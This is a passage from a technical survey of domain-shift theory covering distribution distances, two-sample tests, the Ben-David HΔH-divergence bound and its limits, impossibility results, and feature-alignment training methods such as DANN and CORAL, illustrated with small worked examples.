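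When the gap between the means grows from 1 to 4, Wasserstein quadruples, while KL and squared Fréchet grow sixteenfold. Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and MMD level off. At a gap of 40, total variation would be almost exactly 1 and squared MMD 1.15, hardly more than at 4. Levelling off seems reasonable for explaining errors, since an error rate can't exceed 100%, but it also means that the distance is nearly the same for a distant domain and a very distant one.

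For two point masses at different locations, KL is infinite and total variation is 1, whether the points are 0.1 or 10 apart. The other three distances are small when the points are close and larger when they are far apart. Real data sets resemble point masses. Two collections of photographs almost never contain the same image, so if we treat the samples themselves as the distributions, they don't overlap.

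### Estimating a distance from samples

Because of this lack of overlap, f-divergences are hard to estimate. Plugging two samples of continuous data into the formulas gives a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL, even when both samples come from the same distribution. One can first estimate the densities or bin the data, but this works badly in high dimensions, where most bins are empty. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that one established estimator of KL can converge arbitrarily slowly, and that another converges only to a lower bound on it. For total variation, they also compute only lower bounds, using MMD and Wasserstein.

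MMD is much easier, since one just replaces each expected similarity with an average over the samples. For m source points xᵢ and n target points yⱼ, the estimate is

(1/(m(m−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ,xⱼ) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ,yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ,yⱼ).

The condition i ≠ j leaves out each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel. This makes the estimate unbiased, although it can be slightly negative. A second version keeps those terms and is never negative, but it is too high on average. The difference is large in small samples. With source points 0 and 1, target points 1 and 2, and a bandwidth of 1, the unbiased estimate is 0.04 and the biased one is 0.43.

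Gretton and colleagues prove that the typical error of the MMD estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, whatever the number of dimensions, so four times as much data halves the error. Computing time is a bigger problem because it grows with the square of the sample size. With 10,000 images per domain, the estimate requires comparing about 200 million pairs.

Even if the two domains are identical, two samples will differ a little by chance. The usual way to allow for this is a permutation test:

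1. Compute the MMD between the source sample and the target sample.
2. Pool the two samples, divide the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and compute the MMD between the groups.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Count how often a random division gives an MMD at least as large as the real one.

If the domains are identical, the real division is equivalent to a random one, so its MMD should not stand out. The p-value is (count + 1)/(number of random divisions + 1), where count is the number of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the real one. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) uses this formula to compare bacterial samples. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) gives a typical example, with 70 points in each sample, 2,000 random divisions and a threshold of 5%. Repeating the computation this many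 times is slow. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes an alternative that runs hundreds of times faster, but its power (the probability of detecting a real difference) is lower by a factor of about √2.

The test also assumes that the examples within a domain are independent. Camera traps often take several photographs of one animal in a row, which violates this assumption. A long burst of the same deer at one camera can produce a tiny p-value even if the two cameras' photographs would be similarly distributed over a year.

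Wasserstein distances avoid the problem of overlap, but their estimates can converge extremely slowly. According to *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018), for a distribution with a density in d dimensions, the expected distance between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from is at least of order n^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as much in 100 dimensions. The features of an image network usually have hundreds of dimensions. The Wasserstein estimator is simple to compute in any dimension, which is partly why Sriperumbudur and colleagues recommended it, but the estimate can still be far off.

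The slow rate is to some extent a worst case. Discrete distributions have a rate that does not depend on the dimension, and *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the rate for a single distribution can change radically as the sample grows. An easy precaution is to split the source data in half at random and measure the distance between the halves. If the halves are nearly as far apart as the source and target, the measured distance to the target mostly reflects sampling error.

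The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, but with 512 features, each covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries to estimate. A few hundred target images are not nearly enough to estimate them well.

### The choice of kernel and representation

Changing the bandwidth can change the MMD more than changing the domains does. For the two normal distributions with means 1 apart, squared MMD is 0.18 at a bandwidth of 1, 0.03 at a bandwidth of 0.1 and 0.01 at a bandwidth of 10. Almost every pair of points counts as dissimilar under a very narrow kernel, including pairs from the same domain, and as similar under a very wide one. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic at all three bandwidths, so MMD would distinguish the domains with unlimited data, but in a finite sample noise can easily hide the difference.

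For this reason, *Bellman Contraction under MMD* warns that MMD values are not comparable across kernels, and it compares kernels by the power of the permutation test instead. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) notes that some methods choose the kernel's settings to maximise power. This makes sense for testing whether two domains differ at all. It is less clearly right for explaining a model's errors, because the model may not use the difference that is easiest to detect.

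The choice of representation raises the same problem. Comparing raw pixels is not very informative, so researchers usually compute distances on a network's features, which discard information. Total variation and KL are never larger on the features than on the inputs. A small distance on features can therefore mean that the domains are alike or that the network has removed what separates them.

Wasserstein and Fréchet distances also depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 increases the Wasserstein distance tenfold and the squared Fréchet distance a hundredfold. Dividing the final classifier's weights by 10 cancels the effect on the predictions, so two networks can give the same answer to every image even though the Wasserstein distance between source and target is ten times as large in one as in the other. Comparing raw Wasserstein distances across networks is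 therefore risky. Total variation and KL don't change under such rescaling.

Comparing data sets on one fixed representation is safer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used CLIP features to rank image data sets by their distance from a training set. They computed four distances: the Fréchet distance, a kernel distance that is a form of MMD, a distance to the average image of each training class, and a distance that compares images with the text of the class names. They repeated the ranking with three versions of CLIP of different sizes. For each of the first three distances, the rankings agreed well across versions, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The text-based distance gave unstable rankings, and they never used it alone.

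The agreement is reassuring, but all three networks are versions of CLIP with the same kind of training, so they may miss the same differences between data sets. Agreement on the order of the data sets also doesn't show that the order matches any model's loss of accuracy, which needs a separate test.

### A significant difference may do no harm

A low p-value is evidence that two distributions differ, but it does not measure how much they differ or whether a model will do worse. Suppose a single feature has a standard normal distribution in the source, and its mean is 0.01 higher in the target. With a million examples from each domain, the gap between the sample means would be about seven times its standard error, so a test for a difference in means would reject equality. But the total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.004. If the relation between the feature and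 the label has not changed, a classifier that uses only this feature can lose at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) describes two problems with testing whether distributions are exactly equal. With enough data, the test will practically always reject, because no two real distributions are exactly the same. It may also fail to reject when there is too little data, even if the difference is large, so a high p-value doesn't show that the domains match.

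Gretton and colleagues illustrate the second difficulty with an example in which no test could work. Draw m² points from a continuous distribution P, and let Q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. P gives those points zero probability, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1. But a sample of m points from Q contains no repeats about 60% of the time, and such a sample looks exactly like one from P. Starting with more points can make the chance of detecting the difference as small as one likes.

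Liu and Gandy propose reversing the test. They assume that the distance is at least a chosen margin θ and look for evidence against that assumption. Rejecting it supports the claim that the domains are close, with a controlled risk of being wrong. One version of their test uses a normal approximation, which can give too many false positives when the margin is small, and a more cautious version uses resampling.

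This is a better question, but someone still has to choose θ. Liu and Gandy suggest computing it as the smallest difference that the test could detect with a given power. That margin depends on the sample size and the kernel, not on how many extra mistakes a hospital could tolerate, and MMD itself provides no way to connect the two.

### Distances in the colour-and-shape example

In the colour-and-shape example, each distribution is known exactly, so there is no sampling error. The table gives the total variation distance between the pooled source and the target for different choices of what to compare.

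| What one compares | Total variation | Target labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 0 | No |
| Shape alone | 0 | No |
| Shape and colour together | 0.375 | No |
| Shape and label | 0 | Yes |
| Colour and label | 0.75 | Yes |

The first two figures are zero because each colour and each shape makes up half of the inputs in both domains. For the third, the share of each of the four combinations of shape and colour changes by 0.1875, for example from 0.3375 to 0.15. These changes add up to 0.75, and the distance is half of that, 0.375. For the fourth, colour and label match in 85% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs, a difference of 0.75.

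Colour and shape both have a distance of 0 between the domains, yet the colour classifier's error rises by 75 points and the shape classifier's doesn't rise. Using another distance wouldn't help, because colour has the same distribution in both domains and every distance between identical distributions is zero. A permutation test on colour would reject no more often than its false-positive rate, however many images it used.

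Comparing both inputs together can reveal the change, depending on the distance used. With shape and colour coded as 0 or 1, MMD with a linear kernel is still zero, because it compares only the means, and both stay at 0.5. The squared Fréchet distance is 0.07, because the covariance between shape and colour changes from positive to negative. The Wasserstein distance is 0.375, because the optimal transport plan changes one of the two bits in 37.5% of cases.

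But the distance between the input distributions does not determine how much accuracy a classifier loses. A different target could have the same shares of the four inputs but keep the source's chance of label 1 for each input. This would be covariate shift, and the total variation on inputs would again be 0.375. The colour classifier would be wrong 25.9% of the time, a rise of 11 points, and the shape classifier 47.4% of the time, a rise of 22 points. In the real target, only the colour classifier gets worse. As in the flu clinic example, the unlabelled data are the same either way, so we can't tell from them which classifier will lose more accuracy.

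Distances that include the label correctly indicate whether each classifier's error rises on the target domain. Total variation is 0 for shape and label and 0.75 for colour and label, exactly the rises in the two classifiers' error. But computing these distances requires labelled target data, which can also be used to measure the error directly.

A large distance can be just as misleading, because the model's error may not change. Suppose a new hospital's images match the old one's, except that its software adds a small watermark to the corner of each. No image from one hospital could have come from the other, so total variation on the images is 1 and KL is infinite. A model that ignores the watermark has the same error at both hospitals. The Wasserstein distance would be smaller for a fainter watermark, but not zero.

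Measuring the distance on the model's own features could fix this. If the watermark doesn't affect those features, the distance correctly drops to zero. But the fix doesn't work in the colour-and-shape example, where a network whose features contain only colour also has a distance of zero but still fails on the target.

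## Classifier-based distances and the target-error bound

A distance that explains errors should ignore differences that would not affect any classifier in use, such as the watermark. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines such a distance and uses it to derive the best-known upper bound on target error.

They start from a simpler bound that uses total variation. For any classifier h that predicts label 0 or 1,

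ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(S,T) + min{E_S|f_S(X) − f_T(X)|, E_T|f_S(X) − f_T(X)|}.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the source and target errors, and d₁ is twice the total variation distance between the input distributions. f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the probabilities that input x has label 1 in each domain, so the last term measures how much the labelling rule changes. For the colour classifier in the colour-and-shape example, the bound is 0.15 + 0.75 + 0.64 = 1.54. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) uses the total variation distance itself, which lowers the bound to about 1.19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so neither bound rules out any value of the target error.

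d₁ is hard to estimate from samples. It also covers every possible event, and Ben-David and colleagues object that a classifier of limited complexity can be wrong only on certain sets of inputs.

### Counting only what the classifiers can notice

Let H be a class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. The H-divergence is

d_H(S,T) = 2 sup over h in H of |P_S(h(X) = 1) − P_T(h(X) = 1)|.

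This is the definition of total variation with two changes. The events are limited to those that some classifier in H can pick out, and the factor of 2 makes the scale run from 0 to 2. The idea came from *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, by Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, which introduced the A-distance for any chosen collection A of events.

Limiting the events makes it possible to estimate the H-divergence from samples. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is by the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. If it is finite, the H-divergence between two samples converges to the value for the distributions themselves as the samples grow, whatever the distributions are.

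But the H-divergence can miss the changes that cause errors. Suppose shape determines the label in both domains. Colour agrees with shape in every source image and disagrees with it in every target image, and each shape and each colour makes up half of the images in each domain. Let H contain four classifiers, which follow shape, colour, or the opposite of either. All four predict 1 for half of the images in each domain, so the H-divergence is 0, even though the colour classifier is always right in the source and always wrong in the target.

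An error is a disagreement between the classifier and the correct label. The correct labels are unknown in the target, so Ben-David and colleagues use disagreements between two classifiers instead. This gives the HΔH-divergence:

d_HΔH(S,T) = 2 sup over h, h′ in H of |P_S(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) − P_T(h(X) ≠ h′(X))|.

In the example, the colour and shape classifiers never disagree in the source and always disagree in the target, so the HΔH-divergence has its largest possible value, 2.

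The theory's founders missed this distinction at first. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) stated the bound with the H-divergence, and in the example above that bound would have put the colour classifier's target error at zero. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues) restated it with the HΔH-divergence and described the change as a small correction.

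### Measuring the distance with a domain classifier

The H-divergence is large when some classifier in H can tell which domain an input came from. This suggests a way to estimate it, and the result is known as the proxy A-distance:

1. Take equal numbers of inputs from the source and the target, and ignore any labels they have.
2. Give every source input the new label 0 and every target input the new label 1.
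3. Train a classifier from H to predict these new labels.
4. Measure its error e, preferably on inputs held back from training, because a flexible classifier can memorise the ones it has seen.
5. Compute 2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 50%, which gives a distance of 0. A perfect one gives 2.

In the colour-and-shape example, shape and colour agree in 67.5% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. The best unrestricted domain classifier checks whether they agree. It is wrong 31.25% of the time, so the proxy A-distance is 0.75. A linear classifier can't check whether two bits agree. At best, it singles out one of the four inputs, which gives an error of 40.6% and a distance of 0.375.

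The H-divergence of the linear class understates the difference between domains that matters for error. One linear classifier can predict 1 when either bit is 1, and another can predict 1 only when both are. The two disagree exactly when shape and colour differ, so the HΔH-divergence of the linear class is 0.75, twice its H-divergence.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Finding the best linear domain classifier is computationally intractable in general, so people train an approximate one, which tends to make the distance look smaller. The H-divergence is also no larger than the HΔH-divergence. A valid bound on target error needs a value at least as large as the HΔH-divergence, but the proxy tends to be too small.

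The 2006 paper tried the proxy on a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The source was financial news and the target was biomedical abstracts. The experiment compared three representations of the words: the original three million features, a random projection of those features to 200 dimensions, and structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how often they occur with features common to both domains.

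| Representation | Source training loss | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart about 95% of the time. The random projection made them hard to separate, but it also removed much of the information the tagger needed. (The paper's text describes the target error as much lower with the random projection than with the original features, which contradicts its table.) Three representations are too few to establish a relation between distance and error, but the random projection shows that a small distance doesn't help when the source loss is high.

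### Deriving the bound

The bound compares h with h*, the classifier in H that has the lowest sum of source and target error. That sum is the joint error:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

If λ is small, a single classifier works well in both domains. Write ε_S(h,h*) and ε_T(h,h*) for the probability that h and h* disagree on a source input and on a target input. The derivation then takes five lines:

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h,h*)
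2. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h,h*) + |ε_T(h,h*) − ε_S(h,h*)|
3. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h,h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T)
4. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T)
5. = ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ

Line 1 is the triangle inequality for errors. When h is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree. Line 2 replaces their disagreement on the target with their disagreement on the source, plus the difference between the two disagreements. Line 3 bounds this difference by half the HΔH-divergence, because half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair of classifiers in H. Line 4 applies the triangle inequality again on the source, where h and h* can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Line 5 writes the sum of h*'s source and target errors as λ.

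The proof does not require the labelling rule to be the same in both domains. If the rule changes so much that no classifier has low error on both, λ is large. The two annotators disagree about 20% of the same sentences, so λ is at least 0.20, but the HΔH-divergence is 0 because the sentences are identical.

To use the bound, one has to estimate its terms from data. The source error needs only labelled source data. The HΔH-divergence needs unlabelled inputs from both domains, so it is available in domain adaptation but not in domain generalisation. Estimating it from m inputs per domain adds a correction for sampling error, which with probability at least 1 − δ is enough to cover the gap:

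4 √[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where d is the VC dimension of H.

This correction can be very large. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers with 1,600 features and a VC dimension of 1,601. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each product type. With 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.05, the correction is 9.7, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews per product type. They say they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and they left the correction out of their comparison.

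λ can't be estimated without target labels, because it includes the target error of h*. Someone with enough labelled target data to estimate it accurately would have little need to adapt a source classifier, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. They assumed that λ was negligible for the reviews and ignored it. Their reason is plausible: a classifier that gives positive weight to positive words and negative weight to negative ones should work for books and for kitchen equipment. It is still an assumption about the target labels, which the unlabelled reviews can't confirm.

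### The bound on the colour-and-shape example

The table gives the bound for the colour and shape classifiers under different choices of H. The source distribution is the pooled source data, and the bound includes no sampling correction because the distributions are known exactly.

| Inputs that H can use | Classifier | Source error | ½ HΔH-divergence | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
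| Colour | Colour | 0.15 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Shape | Shape | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both | Colour | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.025 | 0.90 |
| Both | Shape | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.125 | 0.25 |

If colour is the only feature, H contains only four classifiers. Following colour gives errors of 0.15 and 0.90, a sum of 1.05. Predicting the opposite gives 0.85 and 0.10, a sum of 0.95. Always predicting the same label gives 0.50 in each domain, a sum of 1.00. λ is the smallest sum, 0.95, and it accounts for nearly all of the bound.

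This correctly identifies the cause, since colour predicts the opposite label in the target domain and no classifier based on colour can work in both domains. Source data can still be useful when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues mention the extreme case in which every target label is the opposite of the source label. This makes λ large, but anyone who knew about the reversal could train on the source and flip the predictions.

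With both inputs and all 16 possible classifiers, λ falls to 0.50, because the class now includes the shape classifier, whose error is 0.25 in each domain. The divergence rises to 0.375, the full total variation distance between the inputs, because for any set of inputs, some pair of classifiers now disagrees on exactly that set. In general, a larger class can only lower λ and raise the divergence. Large neural networks are flexible enough to separate almost any two sets of images, so for them the HΔH-divergence is close to total variation and loses much of its advantage over it.

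All four bounds are valid, but three are above 1 and so rule out no possible error rate. The fourth limits the shape classifier's target error to 0.75, three times the true figure. The bounds can be loose even without a shift. If the target were identical to the source, the colour classifier's bound would be 0.15 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.45, because λ counts the same unavoidable errors two more times.

The last two rows of the table show a more serious problem for explaining failures. The bound is lower for the colour classifier than for the shape classifier, although the colour classifier does far worse on the target domain. Within a given hypothesis class, the divergence and λ are the same for every classifier, so the bound ranks classifiers by source error alone, as ERM does. It therefore can't explain why networks with equal source error performed so differently on the tumour data.

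A low upper bound guarantees a low target error, but a high one leaves open whether the error is low or high. For example, the divergence can reach its maximum of 2 if some classifiers in H detect the watermark, even when the model in use ignores it.

### Other losses and tighter bounds

The HΔH-divergence applies to right-or-wrong classification. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended it to other losses, such as the squared error of a model that predicts a quantity. Their discrepancy distance is

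disc(S,T) = max over h, h′ in H of |E_S[ℓ(h(X), h′(X))] − E_T[ℓ(h(X), h′(X))]|.

For classification errors, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be 0 for different distributions. For example, with squared error and the predictors h(x) = wx, where w is between −1 and 1, the squared difference between two predictors is (w − w′)²x². The discrepancy is therefore four times the difference between the average of x² in the two domains. A coin toss that gives +1 or −1 and the standard normal distribution both have an average x² of 1, so their discrepancy is 0. This is the right value for this class, because the average squared difference between any two of its predictors is the same in both domains. Richer classes can remove this limitation. Mohri's lecture slides show that with squared error and functions built from a Gaussian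 kernel, on a closed and bounded set of inputs, the discrepancy is 0 only when the distributions are identical.

The same paper replaces λ. Let h_S be the best classifier in H for the source and h_T the best for the target. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + ε_S(h,h_S) + disc(S,T) + ε_S(h_S,h_T).

When the same classifier is best in both domains, the last term is 0, and this bound is never larger than the one with λ. With shape alone, h, h_S and h_T are all the shape classifier, and the bound is 0.25, which equals the true target error. With colour alone, h_S and h_T disagree on every input, so the bound is 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.10, the same as before. With both inputs, the bound for the colour classifier is 1.475, which is worse than the 1.025 in the table, so neither bound is always better.

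Mohri's slides tighten the result by choosing the comparison classifiers to make the total as small as possible. With a single comparison classifier g, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ disc(S,T) + min over g in H of [ε_S(h,g) + ε_T(g)].

With both inputs available, the bound is 0.95 for the colour classifier and 0.625 for the shape classifier, against true errors of 0.90 and 0.25. It ranks the two classifiers correctly, and both values are below 1. But the best g for the shape classifier is the shape classifier itself, so its bound is its target error plus 0.375. A bound can become tight by including the error it is supposed to predict, but such a bound is useless without target labels.

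Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh also proved a guarantee for certain kernel methods that compares a model trained on the source with the model the same method would have produced from labelled target data. If the labelling rule is the same in both domains and a function in the class fits it, the losses of the two models on any single input differ by at most a constant times √(disc/r), where disc is the discrepancy and r is the strength of the penalty on complicated models. Reducing the discrepancy to a quarter of its value therefore halves this limit. The guarantee holds for every input, whereas the earlier bounds cover only the average. It has no λ term because it assumes that the labels are consistent.

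They suggested using this result to choose weights for the source examples that minimise the discrepancy between the weighted source and the target. No weighting can bring the discrepancy below 0.30 if two classifiers disagree only in a region that contains 30% of the target examples and no source examples. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, later gave up fixed weights and reported better guarantees and experimental results than those of discrepancy minimisation.

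Another approach is to compute the discrepancy over only part of the class, for example the classifiers close to a good one. This local discrepancy can be much smaller than the one over the whole class. However, *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that it can't be estimated in standard domain adaptation, so the resulting bounds are of little use to an algorithm.

### Why some assumptions are not enough

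*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a better method or proof could do without one of the bound's conditions, for methods that have labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance between the input distributions, and a small λ.

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee adaptation? |
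|---|---|
| Small distance and small λ | Yes, by the bound |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Covariate shift and small distance | No |

For the two combinations that fail, *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a stronger form of the theorems, in which a learner's target error can exceed one half with probability above one half. These results show that assuming covariate shift adds surprisingly little by itself, even though it means the labelling rule hasn't changed.

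The proofs use pairs of tasks with the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data but different target labels. The learner receives the same input in both tasks, so it behaves the same way on both and must do badly on at least one.

A learner can fail under covariate shift even when λ is small. In a simplified example, shape and colour always agree in the source images and always disagree in the target images. The label is the shape in one task and the colour in another. Within each task, the labelling rule is the same in both domains and one classifier is always right, so λ is 0. But the source labels fit both rules equally well, and each prediction on a target image is right in one task and wrong in the other. The learner's two target errors therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. The distance is as large as possible here, so the bound allows for this failure.

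An example of covariate shift with a small distance uses 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line, which alternate between source and target. H contains classifiers that predict one label to the left of a cut-off and the other to its right. Any two of them disagree on an interval, or on everything outside one, and such a region contains almost the same share of the source points as of the target points. Half the HΔH-divergence is therefore at most 0.002. The source points all have label 0 in each of two tasks, while the target points all have label 0 in one task and label 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both tasks because no point occurs in both domains, so no point changes its label. The learner again can't tell which task it faces, so its target errors in the two tasks add up to 100%. In the task where the target labels are all 1, λ is about 1.

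This second example is unrealistic, since real labels rarely alternate between neighbouring points. It still proves that a guarantee has to exclude such cases by assumption, and assuming a small λ is one way to do so.

Ben-David and colleagues also examined a common remedy for covariate shift, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs. They found pairs of tasks with identical training data in which this weighting greatly improves the result in one task and makes it much worse in the other. A user therefore cannot determine from the training data which case applies.

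More unlabelled target data can provably help under stronger assumptions, but the amount required may be impractical. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assumed that the domains are closely related and that a small class of classifiers contains one that is perfect on the target. Even then, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and with enough of them the learner needs no more labelled source data than in an ordinary learning problem.

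### The case for the bound

The bound identifies which quantities must be small for a guarantee, and the impossibility theorems show that neither the distance nor λ can simply be dropped. Supporters of the theory don't claim that the bound predicts an error rate. Ben-David and colleagues chose to assume very little about how the domains are related, and they accept that the result can only be relative to the best joint classifier.

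They also argue that λ is usually small in practice. In the 2006 paper, they acknowledged that one can construct tasks in which a classifier fits the source perfectly and every classifier fails on the target, but they did not expect this in realistic problems if the class was rich enough. The camera-trap tests by Teterwak and colleagues provide some support. A model trained on every location reached 92.4% accuracy at the locations that were new to CLIPood. If it did about as well at the other locations, one classifier can handle both sets of cameras, so λ is small.

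The bound can then help to find the cause of the failure. Rearranged, it gives

½ d_HΔH(S,T) ≥ ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) − λ.

CLIPood did badly at the new locations. If its source error was low and λ was small, the HΔH-divergence must have been large, so the inputs differed in ways that its class of networks could detect. In that case, a contradiction between the labelling rules would not explain the poor performance. This reasoning requires a model trained on labelled target data, so it can only explain a failure after it has happened.

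Blitzer and colleagues used product reviews of clothing as the target and measured their distance from four sources with a variant of the proxy that runs from 0 to 1. Books were furthest away at 0.78, followed by DVDs at 0.715, electronics at 0.447 and kitchen appliances at 0.336. More distant sources led to higher target error, which is some evidence that the bound's distance term tracks actual error. The test was small, with four sources and one target, and it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for modern networks.

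The theory also predicts when source data stop being useful if some labelled target examples are available too. According to an approximate version of the bound, this happens once the number of labelled target examples exceeds d/A², where d is the VC dimension and A is the distance plus λ. With d = 1,601 and the distance of 0.715 for DVDs, the threshold is about 3,130 target reviews, beyond which even an unlimited supply of DVD reviews would make the classifier worse. The experiments broadly matched this prediction, since it was best to ignore the source when there were enough clothing reviews.

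The divergence can also help in choosing how to mix several sources. No single source has to resemble the target, as long as some mixture of them does. Blitzer and colleagues describe a made-up task of predicting sex from height, with more women than men in the training data and a different balance in the target. Giving more weight to the men's data brings the mixture closer to the target and corrects the height cut-off.

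None of this removes the need for an assumption about λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still uses the three-term bound as its starting point for domain adaptation, but cautions that it is "not a magic transfer theorem", because making the inputs look alike can't help if the best shared classifier is bad. Many training methods try to make source and target representations indistinguishable, and people often justify this as minimising two of the bound's three terms, as *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) notes. In the colour-and-shape example, a network could reduce the divergence from 0.75 to 0 by discarding shape and keeping only colour. Its source error would stay at 15%, but λ would rise from 0.50 to 0.95.

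## Training models to shrink the distance between domains

If the distance between domains causes the drop in accuracy, training a model to shrink that distance should reduce the drop. Researchers have developed many methods for doing this, called alignment methods. Their aim is usually to build better models, but their results also test the explanation. The test is imperfect because benchmarks usually report accuracy but not how far apart the domains remain after training. When a method fails to improve accuracy, it may not have shrunk the distance, or it may have shrunk it without any benefit.

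### How alignment training works

The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, which Ganin and Lempitsky proposed for domain adaptation. As Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, describe it, the network has three parts. A feature extractor r computes the representation. A task classifier c predicts the label from the representation, and a domain discriminator d estimates the probability that the input came from the target. For an input x with domain label y (0 for source, 1 for target), the discriminator's loss is

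L_D(x, y) = −(1 − y) log(1 − d(r(x))) − y log d(r(x)).

Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source inputs and an equal batch of unlabelled target inputs, and compute their features.
2. Compute the task loss L_T on the source batch and the average domain loss L_D on both batches.
3. Adjust d to lower L_D.
4. Adjust c to lower L_T.
5. Adjust r to lower L_T − αL_D, which keeps the features useful for the task but makes the domains harder to tell apart.

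The weight α balances the two aims. In practice, programmers put a gradient reversal layer between r and d. This layer passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so ordinary gradient descent can carry out steps 3 to 5 at once.

This procedure shrinks the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target features, one of the distances from the earlier sections. With logarithms to base 2, the best possible discriminator would have an average loss of 1 minus this divergence, so raising that loss lowers the divergence. As with the proxy A-distance, a weak discriminator makes the domains look closer than they are.

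MMD and CORAL (short for correlation alignment) need no discriminator. They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

average task loss + α × average of penalty(i, j) over pairs of domains i and j.

For MMD, the penalty is the squared MMD between the two batches of features. CORAL compares only their means μ and covariance matrices C. Apart from scaling constants, its penalty is

‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²,

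where the second term adds up the squared differences between matching entries. The Fréchet distance depends on the same means and covariances, so CORAL misses the same differences.

### How alignment can raise the error

Even perfect alignment can make a model worse. Suppose positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, and the representation has the same distribution in both. Any classifier that uses this representation predicts "positive" for the same share p of inputs in each domain. Its source error is at least |p − 0.5| and its target error is at least |0.9 − p|, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore gets at least 40% of the target wrong.

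In the flu clinic example, aligning the two seasons can be worse than leaving them unaligned. In summer 5% of patients have flu, and in winter 30% do, so with any exactly aligned representation the summer and winter errors add up to at least 25%. Predicting flu for everyone with a cough gives errors of 10.5% and 13%, which add up to 23.5%. Coughing is the one useful feature, but it is more common in winter, so exact alignment would have to remove or distort it.

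Zhao and colleagues (2019) proved a general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. Write d_JS for the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, Y for the labels and Z for the features. Then

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]²,

provided that the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. The proof goes from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions, and finally to the target labels. The first step covers a distance of at most √ε_S and the last at most √ε_T. The middle step is at most d_JS(Z_S, Z_T), because the classifier computes its predictions from the features. By the triangle inequality,

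d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ √ε_S + d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_T.

Since (√ε_S + √ε_T)² is at most 2(ε_S + ε_T), rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

For label shares of 50% and 90% and exact alignment, this bound is only 0.073. The same three steps with total variation give

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ TV(Y_S, Y_T) − TV(Z_S, Z_T),

which recovers 0.4 for exact alignment and gives 0.3 if the features still differ by 0.1.

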